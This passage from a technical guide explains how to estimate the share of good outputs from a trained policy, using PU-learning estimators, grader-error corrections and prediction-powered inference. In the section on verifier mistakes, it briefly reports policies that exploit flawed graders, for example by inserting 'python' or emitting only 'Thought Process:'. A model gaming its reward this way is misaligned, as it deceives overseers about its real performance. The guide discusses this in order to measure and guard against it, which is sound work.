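In the example, the three percentages can serve as the averages. The distance is zero for every share up to 0.60, then 0.09 at 0.65 and 0.20 at 0.70. Plotted against λ, the distance is flat until κ* and then rises in a straight line, which is why the search uses λ instead of t. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2019) points out that the slope of this curve is informative as well as its height. With real samples, the corner at κ* is rounded, so the estimate depends on the choice of cut-off. The method's two versions, KM1 and KM2, set the cut-off differently, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

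The kernel compares every pair of outputs, so 2,000 outputs require 4 million comparisons and 20,000 require 400 million. The method also works poorly when each output has many features. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) reduced their images to 50 features before running KM2. Its average errors on two tasks with small photographs were still 0.17 and 0.33, and the errors varied greatly between runs.

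#### AlphaMax

AlphaMax, introduced in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016), usually works on a classifier's scores, which it divides into bins. Suppose bin i holds a fraction vᵢ of the policy samples. For a candidate share r, the algorithm assigns a fraction ωᵢ of each bin to the good outputs, subject to

Σ ωᵢvᵢ = r,

and picks the ωᵢ under which the two samples are most likely.

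In the example, with each kind of solution in its own bin, a share of 0.6 includes all of the full proofs and 79% of the cited theorems, which gives equal amounts of each, as in the demonstrations. A share of 0.7 would need full proofs to make up 35% of the policy's solutions, but they make up only 30%, so the fit gets worse. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes the last step, which is to plot the log-likelihood against r and return the value at the knee, where the steep fall begins.

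The knee is easy to see with plenty of data, but finding it with less takes judgement, so the curve is worth checking along with the number. The histogram also becomes coarse when there are few demonstrations. With the bin-width rule that Jain and colleagues used, 200 demonstrations give bins about 0.6 standard deviations wide. Wide bins merge different kinds of output, which can only raise κ*.

In its original tests, AlphaMax had lower error than both Elkan and Noto's estimator and a mixture of bell curves on ten of twelve real datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of them. Jain and colleagues later developed a version of the bell-curve method that fits both samples together. It was very accurate on bell-shaped data and much less accurate on data with a sharper peak. Its error averaged 0.11 on the twelve datasets, about twice AlphaMax's.

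#### DEDPUL

Ivanov (2019), in *DEDPUL*, also starts from the scores of a finished classifier, and adds only a cheap calculation. It estimates how common each score is in the two samples and uses the ratio of the two densities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an output is good is t·p_E(x)/p_π(x) if the share is t. Capping this at 1 and averaging over the policy samples gives a new value for the share:

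t_new = average over policy samples of min(1, t·p_E(x)/p_π(x)).

In the example, a search that starts at t = 1 gives 0.68, 0.64, 0.62, 0.61 and so on down to 0.60. The starting point matters because every share below κ* also satisfies the equation, so a search that started at 0.3 would stay there.

That property makes the calculation fragile. If small errors in the estimated densities make the average ratio slightly less than 1, the iteration continues past κ* to zero. This probably explains why the method often returns zero and has to fall back on a different estimator, a weakness that Ivanov reports and Garg and colleagues mention.

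### Best bin estimation from start to finish

Garg and colleagues' best bin estimation replaces the densities with two counts. For a threshold c, let q_π(c) be the fraction of held-out policy samples that score at least c, and q_E(c) the same fraction for demonstrations. The estimate is

α̂ = q_π(c) / q_E(c).

This is the ratio from the definition of κ*, with the search narrowed to sets of high-scoring outputs. If only good outputs score above c, and the demonstrations are representative, the ratio equals α. How the classifier ranks outputs below c doesn't matter, which is an advantage over AlphaMax and DEDPUL, whose guarantees require it to rank every output as the best possible classifier would. Garg and colleagues give a simple two-dimensional example in which training produces the wrong ranking but still leaves only positives at the top.

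Suppose a developer has 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 policy samples, of which 600 are good. Following the paper's 80–20 split, the developer trains a classifier on 800 of each and holds out the other 200 of each. The held-out policy samples include 120 good outputs and 80 bad ones, though the developer can't tell which are which.

The next step is to score the held-out outputs and count how many pass each threshold. A penalty for small counts then decides between thresholds. The developer chooses the c that minimises

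q_π(c)/q_E(c) + (1 + γ)/q_E(c) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n_π)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2n_E))],

where n_π and n_E are the numbers of held-out policy samples and demonstrations. The constant δ is the accepted chance that the error bound fails, and γ is a small safety margin. With the paper's γ of 0.01, a δ of 0.1 and 200 held-out outputs of each sort, the penalty comes to 0.194/q_E(c).

| Threshold | Demonstrations that pass | Policy samples that pass | Bad ones among them (hidden) | Ratio | Penalty | Sum |
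|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 1.000 | 0.194 | 1.194 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 148 | 30 | 0.755 | 0.198 | 0.953 |
| 0.4 | 184 | 126 | 16 | 0.685 | 0.211 | 0.896 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 102 | 6 | 0.638 | 0.242 | 0.880 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 74 | 2 | 0.617 | 0.323 | 0.940 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 33 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 1.436 |
| 0.98 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.375 | 4.850 | 5.225 |

The sum is smallest at a threshold of 0.6, so the estimate is 0.64. The excess over 0.60 comes from the six bad outputs that pass, since 96/160 is exactly 0.60. (The scores here are overconfident, as those of neural networks often are. A calibrated classifier would give no output more than 0.625. This doesn't affect the method, which uses only the ranking.)

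A threshold of 0.2 is too low because it lets in 30 bad outputs, which inflates the estimate to 0.76, and more data would not change that. A threshold of 0.98 lets in no bad outputs, but it is too high because only eight demonstrations and three policy samples pass, and one more passing policy sample would move the estimate from 0.38 to 0.50. The standard error is about 0.05 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.13 at 0.9.

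Without the penalty, the developer would choose the smallest ratio in the table, 0.375, which is low only by chance. Garg and colleagues confirm that minimising the ratio alone gives poor estimates. To allow for the noise, an older estimator by Clayton Scott divides an upper limit for the policy's count by a lower limit for the demonstrations' count. It reports this cautious ratio as its estimate, which pushes the estimate upwards. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, its error was 0.037, against 0.008 for best bin estimation, which uses the cautious ratio only to choose the threshold.

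At the chosen threshold, the sum in the last column, 0.88, is also an upper limit on κ* that holds with about 90% confidence. This limit is much looser than one based on the standard error would be, because it covers all thresholds at once, but it shows how weak a guarantee 200 held-out outputs provide.

As the held-out samples grow, the penalty shrinks and the method can use a stricter threshold. With 20,000 of each, it would choose 0.8 in this example and return about 0.62. Using every output for estimation also improves the estimate, without requiring more data. One can train five classifiers, each on a different four fifths of the data, and score each output with the one that never trained on it. Jain and colleagues did something similar with an ensemble of 100 small networks. In the example, using five classifiers this way would reduce the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.02, if their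 scores are on comparable scales.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the two samples in the line that computes the fractions, so an implementation that follows it literally inverts the ratio.

#### Alternating with classifier training

Best bin estimation depends on a classifier that puts good outputs at the top, and ordinary training works against this. The longer a large network trains to separate demonstrations from policy samples, the more good policy samples it memorises as negatives. Garg and colleagues' remedy, called (TED)ⁿ for "transform, estimate, discard", alternates between estimating the share and training the classifier:

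1. Train the classifier on all the demonstrations and policy samples in the training set for a number of passes, 100 in their main experiments.
2. Estimate the share on the held-out data with best bin estimation.
3. Remove that fraction of the training set's policy samples, starting with the highest scores.
4. Train for one more pass on the demonstrations and the remaining policy samples, then return to step 2. Stop when the training error settles.

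In the example, an estimate of 0.64 means removing 512 of the 800 policy samples used for training and keeping the other 288 as negatives. If the ranking were perfect, the 512 removed samples would be all 480 good ones and the 32 most convincing bad ones.

Step 1 is included because the first estimates are often close to 1, which would leave no negatives. Without it, the method still worked on some tasks, but on one image task the network learned nothing.

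AGILE also removes the highest-scoring outputs, but the fraction it removes was tuned rather than estimated. Both methods risk removing convincing bad outputs from the negatives. Here, those outputs then stay in the top bin and keep the estimate high, so it is worth reading some of the removed outputs before trusting the result.

### Regrouping when some failures look good

All of these estimators return too high a share when irreducibility fails. Yao and colleagues reduce this bias by changing the question. They pick a small set A of outputs, the kind most typical of demonstrations, and count the bad outputs in A as if they were good. The remaining bad outputs then never fall in A, so irreducibility holds for the new problem. Its share is

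α + (1 − α)·P₋(A),

whereas the ordinary estimate is α + (1 − α)β.

In the version of the example where a tenth of the policy's bad solutions are full-looking proofs with a hidden error, β is 0.2 and κ* is 0.68. If A is the set of full proofs, P₋(A) is 0.1 and the new share is 0.64, so regrouping removes half of the bias. Yao and colleagues prove that the new share is always closer to α than κ* is, as long as P₋(A) is below β. If irreducibility already holds, only a set with no bad outputs can meet this condition, and regrouping then changes nothing.

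They find A with a classifier that separates the two samples. Running an ordinary estimator on the regrouped problem also requires a sample from the new "good" distribution. The demonstrations supply most of that sample, but it should also include the bad outputs in A, which nobody can pick out. One approximation is to copy some of the policy's outputs in A into the demonstrations, but the estimate then depends on how many are copied. In the example, adding 67 full proofs to 1,000 demonstrations gives the intended 0.64, while adding 200 gives 0.58, which is below the true share.

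Hirose and colleagues note that regrouping is not statistically consistent, meaning that some error remains however much data there is. Regrouping suits a developer who suspects a modest overlap and has no labels to measure it.

### How the estimators did on benchmarks

In 2021, Garg and colleagues compared most of these methods on data in which half the unlabelled examples were positive. The table gives the average absolute error for their best-performing type of network on each task.

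| Task | (TED)ⁿ | Best bin | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan–Noto | KM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, five classes against five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Photographs, dogs against cats | 0.066 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 against 7 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
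| Film reviews, favourable against unfavourable | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.120 | – |

The alternating method did best in every row, even though the comparison gave the other methods an advantage. For best bin estimation, DEDPUL, AlphaMax, and Elkan and Noto's estimator, the researchers used true labels to stop training the classifier when it was most accurate. A developer wouldn't have those labels, and DEDPUL's own rule for stopping without them worked badly. On the first task, it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78% to 60%.

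The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between best bin estimation and DEDPUL. Alternation can't fix a classifier that starts out ranking examples poorly. With a plain fully connected network on the first task, the alternating method's error rose from 0.026 to 0.225, and DEDPUL had the lowest error, at 0.138.

These are old results from small networks, and a current language model would separate favourable from unfavourable reviews better than any of them. Garg and colleagues also varied the true share, but left out high values for the photographs and film reviews because every method gave trivial estimates there. That omission is more relevant today, because a successful policy ends up with a high share of good outputs, which is where a developer would most want a working estimator.

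### Choosing a classifier without labelled failures

With any estimator, the developer has to decide which classifier to train and when to stop training. Many PU papers base these decisions on a validation set that includes labelled negatives, even though PU learning is meant for settings without them. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) compares seventeen PU methods on four datasets and studies two selection criteria that need no negatives.

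The first, proxy accuracy, rests on an identity. Let a be the fraction of held-out demonstrations that the classifier accepts as good, and r the fraction of held-out policy samples that it rejects. If the demonstrations are representative,

accuracy = 2αa + r − α.

The final α is the same for every classifier, so Wang and colleagues leave it out. In the best bin example, a threshold of 0.6 accepts 80% of the demonstrations and rejects 49% of the policy samples. With α = 0.6, the formula gives 0.85 for this threshold, which is the true accuracy, and 0.87 for a threshold of 0.4. But the formula requires α, the number the developer is trying to find, and a wrong value can reverse the choice of threshold. With any α below 0.5, the threshold of 0.6 would score higher.

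The other criterion, proxy AUC, is the probability that a random demonstration outscores a random policy sample. It needs no value for α. When the policy sample happens to be good, the comparison is a coin toss, so the expected result is

α/2 + (1 − α) × (probability that a good output outscores a bad one).

A classifier that ranks better therefore gets a higher proxy figure on average, but the difference is hard to detect when the share α is high. When α is 0.8, two classifiers whose true figures are 0.9 and 0.7 get proxy figures of 0.58 and 0.54. With 200 held-out outputs of each sort, the standard error is about 0.03, so the worse classifier could easily get the higher proxy figure.

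Wang and colleagues found the two criteria useful for different purposes. One method, chosen by proxy AUC, ranked positives above negatives 93% of the time but had an accuracy of 50%, because its cut-off was useless. A useless cut-off wouldn't harm best bin estimation, which sets its own threshold, so proxy AUC looks like the better choice there. This is an inference, since the study measured how well the methods classified, not how well they estimated the share. No method was best on every dataset, and some early methods did well.

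Both criteria favour any classifier that separates demonstrations from policy samples, even if it relies on phrasing. A classifier that relies on phrasing pushes the estimated share of good outputs towards zero. The criteria are therefore safe for comparing networks and training lengths on features that already exclude style, but not for choosing the features.

#### One sample or two

The same study measured what happens when a method designed for two separate samples runs on a single sample with some positives marked. Marking removes good outputs from the unlabelled set, so the share left behind is lower. If π is the original share and a fraction c of the positives get marked, the remaining share is

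(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

Suppose graders find 200 of the 600 good outputs in a batch of 1,000 and the developer uses those 200 as positives. The other 800 outputs contain 400 good ones, so an estimator run on them would be estimating 0.50 instead of the full batch's 0.60.

Wang and colleagues' correction puts the marked positives back among the unlabelled examples while also keeping them as positives. This raised the accuracy of uPU, a standard PU method, from 80% to 86% on one version of a photograph dataset and from 66% to 77% on a harder version. The correction applies only when the positives come from the policy's own batch, not when they are separate expert demonstrations.

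### PU models that need no training

A newer approach avoids training a classifier for each dataset. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a small transformer, PUICL, on a stream of artificial PU datasets. Given a new table of known positives and unlabelled rows, PUICL returns a probability for each unlabelled row in a single pass.

On 20 tasks made from public tables, most with about 200 known positives and 800 unlabelled rows, PUICL ranked a positive above a negative 88% of the time on average. The figure was 83% for (TED)ⁿ and 84% for the best of the other three methods. Average accuracy was 80% for PUICL and 79% for (TED)ⁿ.

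PUICL doesn't report what share of the unlabelled rows are good. Averaging its probabilities over those rows would give an estimate, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the estimate could be far off. On a task called MONK-3, PUICL ranked pairs correctly 97.5% of the time but classified only 78% of rows correctly, which suggests that its probabilities were in the right order but too high or too low. A developer could instead feed its scores to best bin estimation, which uses only their order.

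The model was trained on tables with 5 to 20 features, 100 to 300 known positives and between 10% and 90% good examples. That number of features would suit a short list of judges' ratings for each output, but it rules out raw text and language model embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The known positives were also representative in all the artificial datasets, so the model did not learn to correct for demonstrations that differ from the policy's good outputs.

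### Matching the estimator to the situation

All of these benchmarks use images, tables of measurements or ordinary text classes such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. None of the experiments in this section tested an estimator on samples from a trained policy. The researchers usually drew the known positives and the hidden ones from the same pool, which makes the known positives representative by construction. They also used negatives that nobody had optimised to look good. An error of 0.03 on photographs is therefore a best case for a policy's outputs.

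Best bin estimation needs an adjustment when the share of good outputs is very low. If α is 0.02, 200 held-out policy samples contain about four good ones, so the developer should generate many more, perhaps 20,000. But this would hardly shrink the penalty below half its old size, because part of the penalty depends on the number of demonstrations. The error bound behind the method multiplies that part by the ratio, which the published algorithm replaces with 1 for simplicity. Restoring the ratio, using its estimated value, cuts the penalty to about a ninth in this case and allows a stricter threshold.

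When α is high, around 0.95, grading outputs is more efficient. Grading a hundred random outputs estimates α with a standard error of about 0.02, without assuming anything about the demonstrations.

Fewer estimators work well on small samples. On the two smallest tabular datasets that Garg and colleagues tried, each with fewer than 200 positives for training, KM2 was nearly as accurate as the alternating method and much more accurate than best bin estimation alone. KM2 had errors of 0.099 and 0.008, compared with 0.071 and 0.007 for the alternating method. Both datasets had ten features or fewer, which suits a kernel method like KM2.

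| Situation | Estimator | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Few demonstrations (under about 200) | KM2 on a handful of features, with best bin estimation on out-of-sample scores as a second opinion | Expect wide error bars and distrust close agreement |
| High-dimensional embeddings | A classifier's scores, then best bin estimation or (TED)ⁿ | The classifier may separate the samples by style |
| α near 0 | Best bin estimation with many more policy samples and the tighter penalty | Convincing failures inflate low shares most, so treat the result as an upper limit |
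| α near 1 | None of these; grade a random sample | The classifier has almost nothing to separate |
| Some failures look like good outputs | Regrouping with a small set | It reduces the bias but doesn't remove it |
| Two quality signals, independent among bad outputs | Hirose and colleagues' equation | Even a mild dependence between the signals biases the estimate |
| Some demonstrations are bad | AlphaMax, run in both directions | It fails when the classifier barely separates the samples |

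## Checking the estimate against labelled samples

A mixture-proportion estimate does not show whether its assumptions hold. The most direct check is to grade a random sample of the policy's outputs by the intended standard and count the good ones. This is also the simplest alternative to using the estimators.

### Grading a random sample

Suppose a mathematician grades 200 random solutions and finds that 120 are good. The estimate is 0.60, with a 95% interval of

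0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07.

This needs no demonstrations and works whether or not the bad outputs are irreducible. It is also more precise than best bin estimation was in the earlier example with 200 held-out outputs of each sort, since the standard error is 0.035 rather than about 0.05.

The formula treats the 200 grades as independent. If they cover only 50 questions, with four solutions to each, they carry less information, because solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between solutions to the same question, the interval widens to ±0.11. The formula is also unreliable when the fraction of good solutions is near 0 or 1. If all 200 solutions are good, it gives 1.00 ± 0, although a true fraction of 0.99 could easily produce that result.

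Graders should label each sample before they see a score or a machine's verdict on it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their labels towards that verdict.

An estimator is still worth running when grading is slow or when there are many shares to estimate. At an hour each, 200 research-level proofs take 200 hours to grade. Auditing 20 checkpoints in each of 10 subjects takes 40,000 grades, at 200 per audit, while an estimator needs only demonstrations in each subject and more samples from the policy. Detecting small changes also takes many grades. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 between two checkpoints requires grading about 1,500 outputs from each. A sensible compromise is to run the estimator on every checkpoint in every subject and audit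 a few of them to see how far off it is.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Graders make mistakes, whether they are people or models. Let s₊ be the fraction of good outputs that a grader passes and s₋ the fraction of bad outputs that it fails. (Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity.) The passes consist of good outputs graded correctly and bad outputs graded incorrectly, so the pass rate is

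p = αs₊ + (1 − α)(1 − s₋).

Solving for α gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening:

α = (p + s₋ − 1) / (s₊ + s₋ − 1).

If the pass rate is 0.65 and the grader passes 90% of good outputs and fails 80% of bad ones, the good share α is (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.64. The raw pass rate is close to α only because the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. With the same grader, the pass rate would be 0.34 if α were 0.2 and 0.83 if α were 0.9.

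Given only these pass/fail grades, a mixture-proportion estimator would return 0.65/0.90 = 0.72, assuming that the grader also passes 90% of the demonstrations. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with s₋ set to 1, so for a pass/fail grade, irreducibility means that the grader never passes a bad output. We can grade some bad outputs to measure s₋ instead of assuming that it is 1.

The measurement comes from a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs that have both the grader's verdict and a trusted human one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate as

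[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²s₋(1 − s₋)/m₋ + α²s₊(1 − s₊)/m₊] / J², where J = s₊ + s₋ − 1.

Here n is the number of outputs with only the machine's grade, and m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. J, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every error, so a poor grader makes the corrected figure very uncertain. In simulations with 1,000 machine grades and 200 calibration outputs, intervals based on this variance contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did.

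The corrected interval is often too wide to support a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to an 11-point difference between two test conditions, which shrank to 3 points with an interval from −15 to +20. When few outputs of one class have labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. The recommender study had only three labels for one class on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates there were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. Because the judge flagged nothing, the formula can't return a defect rate above zero.

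*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, with 164 labelled pairs for calibration. To get an uncertainty interval, it repeatedly redrew both the papers under review and the judge's error rates, each time recomputing the figure corrected for those errors. Someone auditing a policy can do the same by redrawing questions instead of papers.

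#### When the error rates change with the policy

The calibration set doesn't need to have the same good share as the outputs under study, as long as it gives the right values for s₊ and s₋. These values can be reused at later checkpoints only if the error rates stay the same, and those rates may change as the policy improves.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Judges missed more of the mistakes made by stronger models and rejected more correct solutions to hard problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the size of these effects. The fraction of wrong solutions that judges caught fell from 68% to 17% as the solver got stronger. Judges rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems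 and 0.6% to the easiest. The solvers were different models rather than checkpoints of one policy, but a policy also becomes a stronger solver during training.

If α stays at 0.60 but the policy's mistakes become more convincing, so that s₋ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the pass rate rises from 0.62 to 0.74. Correcting it with the old error rates gives a share of 0.77, up from 0.60. The correction therefore increases the false gain from 12 percentage points to 17.

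Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 13 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was better.

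Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its interval, before trusting any comparison. This helps identify unreliable comparisons but can miss some. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not differ detectably between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind the other model.

### Combining a few human grades with many machine grades

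*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the machine's pass rate on a large sample and subtracts the machine's average error on a small random sample that people have also graded. This avoids estimating s₊ and s₋.

Suppose a judge passes 65% of 2,000 outputs. People pass 136 of another 200 (68%), while the judge passes 135 of the same 200 (67.5%). The judge's pass rate on these 200 is 0.5 points too low, so the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate is 65% plus 0.5 points, or 65.5%. The human grades alone would have given 68%. The judge's pass rate was 2.5 points higher on the 200 than on the 2,000, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to contain a larger share of good outputs.

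A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

α̂ = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large sample − judge's pass rate on the small one).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and the best λ. For the grader with s₊ = 0.9 and s₋ = 0.8, a good share of 0.64, 200 human grades and 2,000 machine grades, their formulas give:

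| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.038 |
| Human grades alone | 0.034 |
| PPI | 0.028 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.64) | 0.025 |

Matching PPI++ without a judge would take about 360 human grades. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can beat human grades alone, even with unlimited machine grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

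PPI has a different weakness because it needs human grades from a random sample of the current policy's outputs. Suppose the grades come instead from an earlier checkpoint with a good share of 0.4. The judge passed 48% of those outputs, which is 8 points too many. Subtracting 8 points from the current policy's 65% pass rate gives 0.57, but the true share is 0.64. The Rogan–Gladen correction would get this case right, provided that the judge's error rates hadn't changed. PPI++ is therefore the better choice with fresh grades, and Rogan–Gladen is worth considering only when the grades are old and there is some evidence that the error rates are stable.

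Even with fresh grades, a very poor judge can make the estimate wrong. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5, and its interval excluded the true difference. PPI did better in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), which used it to rank models with human labels on only 5% of items. The intervals had coverage of 89% to 95% on three benchmarks.

The sample also stops being random if people grade the outputs that look most informative. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) sends people the comparisons its system is least certain about. This is a sensible way to find a judge's mistakes, but the average over those comparisons is a poor guide to the average over all comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't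 depend on earlier results, though newer versions of PPI relax this assumption.

With PPI++, the machine grade can be any number attached to each output, such as a judge's verdict or a PU classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is good. If the classifier relies on phrasing, its scores are less useful, but the human grades still correct the average.

### What automatic verifiers get wrong

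Many developers already have an automatic verifier and use its pass rate to estimate the good share. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several types of verifier. The last column shows the pass rate each would give for a policy whose true good share is 0.60.

| Verifier | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed | J | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
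| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The judge has the lowest J but the most accurate pass rate, because its false passes and false failures happen to cancel out at this share of good outputs. A pass rate close to that of a human audit is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is reliable.

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. On general science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Unit tests written by people tend to miss bugs. In one audit, 62% of repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. Language-model judges are usually too lenient, and some pass a response containing only a colon. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In one study, nine frontier judges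 made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

#### How the mistakes affect training

If the verifier also supplies the reward, its mistakes change the policy as well as the estimate. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO, a common algorithm that divides by the standard deviation, σ, of the rewards for answers to the same question. They assumed that mistakes are random, so the chance of one depends only on whether the answer is good. The share of good answers to a question then rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. The speed of this change is proportional to J/σ.

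In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 10,000 Python problems, with unit test results flipped at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
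| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction is as predicted. The paper also claims that noise with a positive J only slows training and doesn't change where it ends up. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the data. According to the paper's analysis, the claim fails when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and many developers use such a penalty.

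At the same J of 0.3, passing bad outputs did more harm than failing good ones. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are the more dangerous error, but their formula suggests this depends on the good share. On a question the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.44 when the verifier passes 70% of bad answers and 0.19 when it fails 70% of good ones, so learning is more than twice as fast in the second case. The two speeds are equal at a good share of 0.5, and above that learning is faster in the first case.

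This holds only for random mistakes. The outcome can be far worse when the policy can learn to trigger a mistake. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the verifier wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. In another case, a judge tended to pass answers that opened with a stock phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as just "Thought Process:". A verifier with such a flaw may have a high J before training, when the policy rarely triggers the flaw. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. The grader used to estimate the good share should also be different from the one that supplies the reward, since otherwise the estimate rises as the policy exploits the grader's flaws.

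### Testing the estimator itself

An audit can show that a mixture-proportion estimate is wrong, but not why. The graded outputs can also help find the cause, because they allow tests with a known answer.

| Demonstrations compared with | Correct result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Other demonstrations, split at random | 1 | The classifier memorises, or the estimator picks out chance lows |
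| Policy outputs graded good | 1 | The demonstrations are not representative |
| Policy outputs graded bad | 0 | Some failures look like demonstrations, or the classifier is too weak to tell them apart |
| A mixture of graded outputs with a known share | That share | One or more of the above |

The graded outputs must not have been used to train the classifier. An audit of 200 outputs will contain about 120 good ones and 80 bad ones, so the results will be rough, but they should reveal large errors.

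The all-good and all-bad tests separate two errors that can cancel in an ordinary estimate. For the policy that sometimes writes full-looking proofs with a hidden error, the good outputs alone correctly give an estimate of 1, but the failures alone give 0.2 instead of 0. That 0.2 is β, which can't be determined from unlabelled data. For the policy that cites theorems far more often than the experts do, the failures correctly give 0, but the good outputs give only 0.2 instead of 1.

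If the good outputs pass their test, the measured β can also be used to correct the estimate. In the first example, the ordinary estimate was 0.68, and (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) gives the true share of 0.60. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, this is valid only while the policy's failures stay the same.

Mixtures with known shares of good outputs, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, show how the error varies with the share. With representative demonstrations, the estimate for a mixture with share t should be t + (1 − t)β. A version that needs less labelling adds known good outputs to the unlabelled sample and checks that the estimate rises by the right amount, but it can't detect convincing failures. If 200 good outputs are added to the 1,000 policy samples in the hidden-error example, the estimate rises from 0.68 to 0.73, exactly as it would if 0.68 had been correct.

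#### Comparing demonstrations with demonstrations

The first test in the table needs no grading. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves, treats one half as if it came from the policy, and runs the whole procedure, including training the classifier. Both halves have the same distribution, so κ* is 1. With a few hundred held-out outputs, an estimate of 0.93 could easily be due to chance, and repeating the split several times shows how much the estimate varies. If the estimate is typically 0.7, the procedure is finding differences that don't exist, and its estimates for the real policy are probably too low as well.

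Passing this test alone proves little, because a classifier that has learned nothing also gives 1. That classifier would also give 1 for the graded failures, so the two tests should be used together.

Splitting the demonstrations by author instead of at random is also worthwhile. If two experts' solutions are all correct but comparing one expert's with the other's gives an estimate of 0.5, the features are measuring personal habits.

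#### Repeating the estimate with other choices

When grades are scarce, a developer can change one part of the method at a time and see whether the estimate changes. A new random seed for the classifier should make little difference. If it makes a large one, the estimate is mostly noise. A second set of demonstrations from a different source should give the same estimate if both sets are representative. If the estimates are 0.35 and 0.60, at least one set is unrepresentative. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two sets of human solutions may differ from the policy's in the same way.

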